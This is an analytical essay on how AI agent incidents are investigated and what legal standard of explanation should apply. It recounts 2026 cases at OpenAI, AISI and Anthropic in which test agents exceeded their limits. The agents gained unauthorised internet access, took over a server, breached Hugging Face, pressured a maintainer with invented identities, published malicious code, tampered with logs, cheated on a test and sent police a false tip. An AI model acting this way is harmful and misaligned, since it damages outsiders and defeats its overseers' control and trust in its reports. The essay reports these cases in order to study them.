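In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages on a shared software server and gaining internet access they weren't allowed to have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they advised that it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

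OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response and that the incident managers did not grasp the importance of the messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This training is a system factor, while the weaknesses in the server were part of the context.

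AISI's incident began differently because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking test. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

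Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. These figures do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI considered whether its own mistake explained the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. But agents also went beyond the limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so AISI concluded that the faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour.

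The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's misconfiguration. It was clearly a cause of the break-ins, since the models could not have reached outsiders without a connection, but it doesn't explain why they attacked real systems once connected.

### Why the models carried on

In July Anthropic answered that question confidently, writing that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Its main evidence was the chain of thought, in which the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

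In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written. It now thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

The new explanation is based on several experiments, most of them on Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic showed each piece of information from the run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled new information as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

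Researchers also reran parts of the episode with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went on to act against targets outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. When the model received an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

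A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. These results support the claim that a clear and recent instruction would probably have prevented the harm. Anthropic cautions that the reruns began partway through and used imperfect imitations of the outside systems.

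The reruns also corrected a more optimistic finding. In July Anthropic had noted that its newest model stopped by itself after recognising a real company, and suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If the chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

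The evidence about what Mythos 5 actually believed is much weaker. When researchers interrupted the run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged that it was possible in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when they described its reply as a private note. Anthropic also used tools that put a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model referred to a simulation, the tools' output indicated that the environment was real. But these tools can produce false output, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause.

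AISI was more cautious from the start. It said that the evidence so far was mixed and that it could not be certain when its agents had understood that their actions were real. Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, wrote its own analysis. According to Fortune (2026), an employee who helped write it said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. That may describe the agent's behaviour fairly, but Hugging Face could only infer the agent's aims from its actions.

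Anthropic had to replace its first explanation within six weeks, even though it had the transcripts, the model and its own researchers. The firm in Case B would start with much less to work with.

### From harm to notice

On 18 July 2026 the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model had filled in a form indicating it might have information about the case.

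Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip arrived, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip does not appear to have diverted police resources, but a detective who took it seriously could not have known where it came from. If a customer's agent had sent it, a 30-day retention period would have expired well before anyone looked.

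Anthropic disclosed the tip in a report on 9 October. It also described a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The company had also found Claude working around restrictions on websites, and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

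The delays in the 2026 cases varied widely:

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester discovered it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, which hosts the software project, before AISI published its report |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one organisation |
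| Police tip | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |

AISI was quickest because its security team received an alert about unusual data transfers while the test was still running. It ended all the runs within an hour. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they already had been.

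The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. They learned of them only because Anthropic had searched its transcripts, which it did only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally start when a company learns of it, so they put little pressure on a company that isn't looking for incidents.

### Who checked the findings

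All three organisations investigated themselves first, and the outsiders who followed depended on them for access. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment for the assessment. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators also said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

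*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) points out that OpenAI chose the period that counted as the incident, 7 to 13 July. Because the investigation concentrated on those days, it offered much less of a check on how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June. It still found that, in that period, about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and some had tried to tamper with logs while attempting to cheat on the test. An investigator therefore can't assume that an agent's records are accurate and should compare them with records the agent could not alter, such as the victim's.

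METR negotiated broader terms with Anthropic. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. AISI also plans a review by METR, and was still settling the review's scope when it published its report. These arrangements are better than relying on a company's word alone, but METR cannot order anyone to accept them, whereas an official accident board could decide for itself which weeks to examine.

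Outsiders without such an agreement saw very little at first. In July Anthropic promised to release one redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter on 2 September that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for or fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with its September assessment, which let other researchers examine the central example.

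Casar also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic later tested the claim itself and found that the filters on one public model would have blocked the three main incidents, while a separate safeguard for coding agents would have blocked two. The company chose the tests and relied heavily on language models to classify the results, which it could not check entirely by hand.

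The victims' ability to challenge these findings depended on what records they had. Hugging Face could publish its own technical account because it had logs of the attack and engineers who could interpret them, while the police had only a completed web form. Neither had a general right to inspect the transcripts or question the staff who ran the tests, and a victim who wanted to dispute an explanation would probably have to sue.

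## Which standard of explanation to require

A legislature could give the victims of an AI agent a right to an explanation, so they would not have to sue for one. It would then have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. Legal scholars have proposed several standards, mostly for public agencies. They disagree about whether the law should examine the reasons for an outcome, its causes, the people responsible or the system as a whole. Others would make companies pay for harm that nobody can explain, or stop them from using systems they cannot explain.

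### The same reasons a person would give

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue that public agencies should have to explain automated decisions to the same standard as human ones. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, describes this standard as "no more, no less".

Olsen and colleagues give the example of a Danish law that compensates parents for lost earnings when they stay at home with a child whose illness is "serious, chronic or long-term". If a council refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, its letter should explain why the illness falls outside the legal category, so that the parent can appeal. Nobody expects the council to describe the caseworker's brain activity, and Olsen and colleagues see no reason to demand the equivalent from software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise says that the duty to give reasons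 that India's Supreme Court recognised in 2010 applies to an administrative decision whatever tool assisted it.

They propose checking whether software meets the standard with an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a questioner can tell a machine's answers from a person's. In Slosser's version, a caseworker and a computer each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official who doesn't know which draft is which finalises the more convincing one, and the agency adds the result to the software's training data.

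Comparing two drafts would catch some that misstate the file or the law, especially when the drafts reach opposite results. But it takes more work than letting the caseworker decide alone, so an agency would probably test only a sample. The more convincing draft also may not be the one that reports why the software reached its result. Danish law requires explanations to be truthful, and an official can't verify that by comparing two texts. Software that learns from the winning drafts may also mainly learn what senior officials find convincing.

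Slosser accepts that the standard could reinforce agencies' reluctance to give details, and that it suits only written decisions with many similar precedents. Human explanations may also be a poor example to follow. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment never mentioned the irrelevant characteristics that had apparently swayed them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent regardless of those characteristics. A model trained on the judges' own decisions might have learned to be swayed by the characteristics without mentioning them.

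Supporters can answer that courts have never required more of officials and can still overturn a decision if its stated reasons don't support it. But the law tolerates hidden influences on people partly because nobody can test for them in a single case. That reason doesn't apply to an agency that can test its software by rerunning it. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, concludes that the existing duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear when an EU body relies on AI.

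### A faithful account of what produced the output

A lender whose explanations only have to sound reasonable could refuse someone because of their race and write that their debts were too high. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, credit notices can discourage discrimination only if they give the real grounds. Disclosing those grounds may matter more now that a 2026 rule has removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results. It is still illegal for lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, and an accurate notice could be an applicant's first evidence that a lender did so.

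"Faithful" can mean several things, and explanation methods give conflicting results. A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying the claim an explanation must make. For example, it could require lenders to name every recorded fact that would have reversed the refusal if changed on its own. Anyone with access to the model could test such a claim by changing the fact and running the model again. The rule would also have to cover facts that matter only in combination.

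The same kind of test works on reasons a language model writes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models questions such as which film's director died later. Each model chose from several candidates with short profiles, then named one it had rejected and what was missing from that profile. One model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film, but adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

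When three models chose among four candidates, adding the fact that a model had said was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Three other models showed no clear effect, and neither did the original three when they had six candidates. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A regulator could detect these errors by reading the file, without access to the model.

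Górski has a different objection, calling technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the rules without helping the borrower. He compares a bank using a credit score to a Polish judge hearing an expert witness. The judge usually follows the expert but cannot justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, he argues, the bank must explain why the score supports a refusal. His argument shows that a faithful account isn't enough for a refused borrower, but the borrower may still need one, because the bank's justification might have nothing to do with the score.

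### A person who did the reasoning

Pasquale would often require a responsible human to work out the reasons for a decision in response to the applicant's arguments. A model can produce the words of a justification, but he argues that a legal decision should reflect someone's real engagement with the case, including some understanding of how a refusal would affect the applicant.

In *Carrascalao*, an Australian immigration case, the minister had more than 700 pages of submissions. Pasquale thinks a minister should personally consider the core arguments but needn't read every page. If there are too many cases for that, he suggests appointing more ministers or having Parliament give the task to more people.

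It is very hard to prove that somebody thought about a decision. Pasquale discusses the legal scholar Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits", which Samaha himself doubted, partly because rubber-stamping is difficult to define and verify. Caputo suggests some practical signs of rubber-stamping, such as officials who approve recommendations faster than they could read them, or who never reject one. An agency could also plant a few drafts with known mistakes and count how many its reviewers catch. These checks could expose an office where nobody considers the cases, but they would not establish how carefully an official considered one applicant's case. British and Australian courts can overturn a decision if an official relied so heavily on technology that they failed to exercise their own discretion, but American law has no such doctrine.

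Posner and Saran's results suggest another drawback, which is that a human who reconsiders a model's recommendation may be swayed by influences that did not affect the model. Pasquale's standard is still attractive where a law calls for judgement or compassion, because sympathy for the applicant may then be relevant, but less so for a rule such as an income limit.

### Reviewing the system

Caputo wants courts to shift much of their attention from the single decision to the system behind it. He thinks making agencies translate a model's output into conventional reasons encourages them to rationalise after the fact, and shows only that they can give a plausible account.

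An agency that relies on AI would add a "Model and System Dossier" to its official record. The dossier would describe what the system does, how much discretion its human reviewers use, and the system's data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring and changes. It would also name the officials responsible and list any information a supplier refused to disclose. A mail-sorting program would need far less documentation than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

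A second rule would require the agency to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected impact whenever a new version of the system substantially changes who gets benefits, which factors matter or how it treats different groups. If the update effectively changed a legal rule, the usual procedure for amending rules would apply.

Courts would then give what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If the agency had completed the required tests and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

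This would probably have helped in Houston, where the school district did not check the teachers' scores it bought. But an audit of a system can't identify the people whose cases the system got wrong. Suppose an audited model decides 100,000 loan applications and gets 98 per cent right. The other 2,000 applicants need an explanation of their own decisions, and the applicant in Case A, whose file contains a stranger's phone bill, could easily be one of them. Caputo's dossier would record what explanations are available for individual decisions, but it wouldn't guarantee that they are any good.

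Caputo also anticipates the objection that this is just more paperwork. He answers that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, so oversight could grow more slowly than the systems it covers. He accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing instead rises in step with the systems' complexity, but nobody yet has the data to tell whether it does.

### Making the authority prove its case

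*Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making* (Szot, 2025) proposes a shorter document for Polish public authorities, called an "Algorithm Card". It would go in the case file and state the system's purpose, input data, general logic, version number and error rates. A checklist would set out what else the authority must tell the person and the court, including which factors most affected the decision.

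Szot's larger change would shift the burden of proof to the authority. At present, a person who challenges an algorithmic decision may have to show that it is defective without knowing how the authority reached it. Under Szot's proposal, the authority would have to prove that its use of the algorithm was lawful and suited to the facts, and that the system works correctly and doesn't discriminate. The more complex and automated the process, the more the authority would have to prove. Courts would treat a missing card as a serious procedural flaw, and they could start doing so before Parliament changes the law.

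Some authorities would struggle to comply. Szot cites a 2023 report by Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which found that the government bodies it examined lacked both full documentation of their algorithms and ways to verify that the algorithms worked. He also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a secret risk-profiling algorithm flagged thousands of families as possible fraudsters. The Netherlands later set up a public register of government algorithms.

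The same card could go in every file, so on its own it would be boilerplate. The checklist is supposed to fix that, but an authority that uses a neural network can choose among methods that rank the factors differently. It is also unclear how an authority would prove that a system doesn't discriminate, rather than just produce average figures that look acceptable. Szot's best answer is that the authority, not the citizen, chose the tool. An authority that can't prove enough about its algorithm can decide the case another way.

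### Paying without explaining, or not using the system

People harmed by an automated system may care more about compensation than about an explanation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats liability without proof of fault as an option when AI's complexity hides the details of a defendant's negligence, but it considers private insurance more efficient for unexpected losses. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), recent reforms and proposals are moving towards presumptions against developers and, in some contexts, no-fault liability.

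The American fund for vaccine injuries shows how people can be compensated without an explanation of what caused their injury. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. The paper proposes similar funds for AI as a supplement to ordinary liability. Such a fund could pay people quickly, but someone would have to define which AI harms qualify, and the fund would not require anyone to find out why the harm happened.

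Compensation is also a poor remedy for a refused loan, because the applicant's loss is hard to value and they may still need the loan. For decisions like this, a legislature could instead ban systems that their users can't explain. The Houston ruling gives some support to this approach, as did the American consumer regulator's view, since withdrawn, that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require explanations of "consequential" decisions, which should deter firms from using models they can't explain.

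A ban could reduce accuracy, so that more people receive wrong decisions with clear explanations. Even Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who defend reason-giving, think machine learning has substantial promise for making public agencies' decisions more effective. A ban is easiest to defend where a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one. It is also less strict than it sounds unless the law specifies what kind of explanation is required, because almost any lender can run SHAP and print the result.

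Applied literally to language models, the ban would prohibit nearly every AI agent. A narrower version would restrict what agents can do without permission. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that nothing can prevent irreversible harm from accumulating without a mechanism that stops an agent when it leaves its tested limits. In Case B, the agent could tidy the database, but another program would block any deletion until a person approved it.

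### Both cases under each standard

Suppose a legislature applied each standard to the private lender in Case A:

| Standard | What the lender must produce | Can it do so today? | Who can check? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | A letter as good as a loan officer's | Yes | Applicant and court, against the file | The lender decides again |
| Faithful account | The facts that produced the score of 20 | Yes for a points model; approximately for a neural network | Anyone with the model and data | A fine or damages |
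| Responsible human | An officer who considered the file and can defend the refusal | Yes, but it takes staff time | Supervisors, from signs such as review times | An officer decides again |
| System review | A dossier and an independent audit | Yes, if the supplier cooperates | Auditors, then a court | The court presumes nothing in the lender's favour |
| Reversed burden | A card, the main factors and proof that the model works | Mostly | Applicant and court | The refusal fails |
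| No use without explanation | An explanation that meets a set test | Depends on the model and the test | Regulator | The lender must stop using the model |

In Case B, the duties would fall on different companies:

| Standard | What somebody must produce | Can they do so today? | Who can check? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | A justification for the deletion | Probably not, since none may exist | Customers could judge only whether it sounds plausible | Ordering a new decision would not restore the records |
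| Faithful account | Records and reruns that show what led to the command | Often, if the model and transcript survive | An opposing expert with the same model version | A presumption against whoever should have kept the records |
| Responsible human | The person who approved the agent's access | Yes, but nobody may have approved the deletion | Investigators, from settings and emails | The firm answers for the access |
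| System review | The maker's tests, monitoring and change history | Yes, if the maker kept them | Auditors | The maker loses any presumption that it took care |
| Reversed burden | Proof that the agent worked properly | Difficult after an obvious failure | A court with expert help | The maker loses that issue |
| Liability without explanation | Proof of the deletion and the loss | Usually | An insurer or court | The claim fails |

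The two cases differ most under the human standard. The lender can meet it easily, perhaps too easily, but in Case B the explanation it requires may not exist. Liability without explanation works better in Case B, because a court can estimate the loss from a deleted database but often cannot do so for a refused loan.

### Choosing by question, stakes and evidence

A better rule would start with what the person or firm needs to find out, because no single standard serves both cases well. An applicant contesting a refusal needs to know the justification for it and the data behind it, while a firm that wants to prevent another deletion needs to know what caused the first one.

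This also works when an outcome is partly a decision and partly an accident. Suppose a bank tells an agent to close inactive accounts and it closes one that a customer uses every day. The customer has suffered a loss, as with an adverse decision, but nobody decided to impose it. The customer needs the bank to restore the account and say which record led to the mistake, while the bank's engineers need to know why the agent misread that record. If a legislature classified every event as either a "decision" or an "accident", either the customer or the engineers would get the wrong explanation.

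The amount of explanation should then depend on the stakes. Pasquale would ask for less when little is at stake, as with a fishing licence, and Caputo and Szot would demand more from systems that do more. For a minor decision that is easy to reverse, a short reason and a human appeal are probably enough. For a loan, a job or a disabled person's care, the organisation should also have to:

- show the person the data it used
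- identify the facts that would have changed the result
- state why those facts justify it
- keep the model long enough for someone to rerun the case.

After a serious accident, the companies should have to preserve their records at once and report causes as they establish them, stating any uncertainty. Compensation shouldn't wait for the full account.

Whoever controls evidence should have a duty to produce it. In Case B, the agent's maker, the model's provider and the cloud host would each have to supply the evidence they hold, so the firm would not be left to explain records it has never seen. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* points out that harm can arise from how components interact, in which case no single company made the combination that failed. Investigators can trace such a failure only if each component's records survive.

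Tiers have a drawback, because companies will argue that their systems belong in a lower one. A single strict rule would avoid those arguments but require a full investigation of even minor decisions, such as a refused fishing licence. A legislature could limit the harm from misclassification by requiring companies to keep basic records in every tier. A company that wrongly treated a serious decision as minor would then still have the evidence when someone challenged the decision.

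### When causes and justifications come apart

In Case A, the lender could truthfully cite the unpaid phone bill as its reason, but that would not justify the refusal if the bill belongs to a stranger. The right remedy would be to correct the file and decide again, because a better letter would not help. If the bill is the applicant's but unpaid phone bills don't predict whether people repay loans, the lender should have to justify using them or stop. A court that only asked whether the explanation was faithful would have to accept the refusal in both situations.

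The reverse problem arises if the lender writes that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. That can be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it isn't one this lender applies. Without the phone bill, the lender's model would have given the applicant a score of 38, and they would have received the loan with the same debts.

Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as we expect of human decision-makers, partly because technical explanation methods are often unreliable. That would help catch decisions that no lawful reason could support. In this example, though, a valid justification would hide the error. The lender should be able to adopt a stricter policy on debt, but it should have to do so openly and apply it to everyone, much as an American agency must make a new decision to rely on new reasons.

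The cause matters less in one situation, when the law dictates the decision. If the law sets an income limit for a benefit and the applicant is over it, the agency has to refuse the application regardless of what its software did, and sending the case back would only delay the refusal. The agency should still fix the software, because the next applicant may be under the limit.

### When the provider does not know

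A provider may disclose everything it has and still be unable to say why its model acted as it did. If the model made an adverse decision, the organisation can usually make the decision again another way. A lender that can't explain the score of 20 can have an officer decide the application, or use a simpler model. It needn't grant the loan, but it shouldn't be able to enforce a refusal that nobody can explain.

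Because an accident can't be rerun, the provider should be able to satisfy its explanation duty by handing over the evidence, describing what it tested and stating what it doesn't know. Punishing the provider for that answer would encourage it to invent a more complete one. Anthropic's withdrawn account of what its models believed shows how easily a confident explanation can be wrong, even when the company has the transcripts. The provider might still have to pay damages, since liability can depend on a defect or a presumption rather than on whether the explanation was complete.

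A provider that cannot explain its system's behavior deserves less leniency if it caused its own ignorance. Retiring the model before anyone could rerun it, or switching off logging to save money, is worse than investigating and failing to find the cause. Courts can distinguish these cases by asking what records a careful company would have kept, which is much easier to answer than why a neural network produced a particular command.

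### What each rule encourages

Companies will adapt to whichever standard a legislature chooses. Under the human standard, the cheapest way to adapt is to write better explanations. A language model can write a specific and courteous letter to every refused applicant, and the fairness experiment by Henning and Langenbach suggests that people would respond well to it even if nobody had checked it for accuracy. Randomly checking letters against the decision model would make sending unchecked ones riskier for the lender.

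A duty to give a faithful account can, on its own, discourage record-keeping, because a company that keeps no transcript can't easily be caught misreporting one. The law therefore has to treat a company with missing records at least as harshly as one with damaging records. It also has to be careful about how claimants can use an explanation in court, because if every early admission becomes evidence of fault, lawyers will reduce incident reports to a date and a sentence. American accident investigators avoid some of this problem by keeping their conclusions out of damages claims while leaving the facts available, and the same approach could work here.

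Requiring a human to be responsible for automated decisions gives organizations a reason to employ people mainly to sign off on them. These reviewers may take the blame for a system they had no time to question, while the managers who set a target of five minutes per case do not. Recording the target and the number of cases per reviewer would at least help a court see who made careful review impossible.

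Caputo's rule on updates encourages companies and agencies to make many small changes. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of applicants, and the rule applies to any update that moves this figure by more than 2 percentage points. Three updates of 1.5 points each would raise refusals to 34.5 per cent without triggering the rule. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one they reviewed. The presumption that follows an audit also gives agencies a reason to look for a lenient auditor, so someone other than the agency should choose the auditor.

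Reversing the burden of proof encourages organisations to keep good records, but it also gives them a reason to stay outside the rule. Szot's proposed amendment would apply only to decisions based on systems the EU classifies as high-risk. An authority could therefore describe its software as a minor aid to a human decision, much as Uber argued that its staff were involved in deactivating drivers. Liability without explanation is harder to avoid this way because it depends on the harm, not on how the company describes its system. Such liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it expects to pay for, but little reason to tell others how to prevent them.
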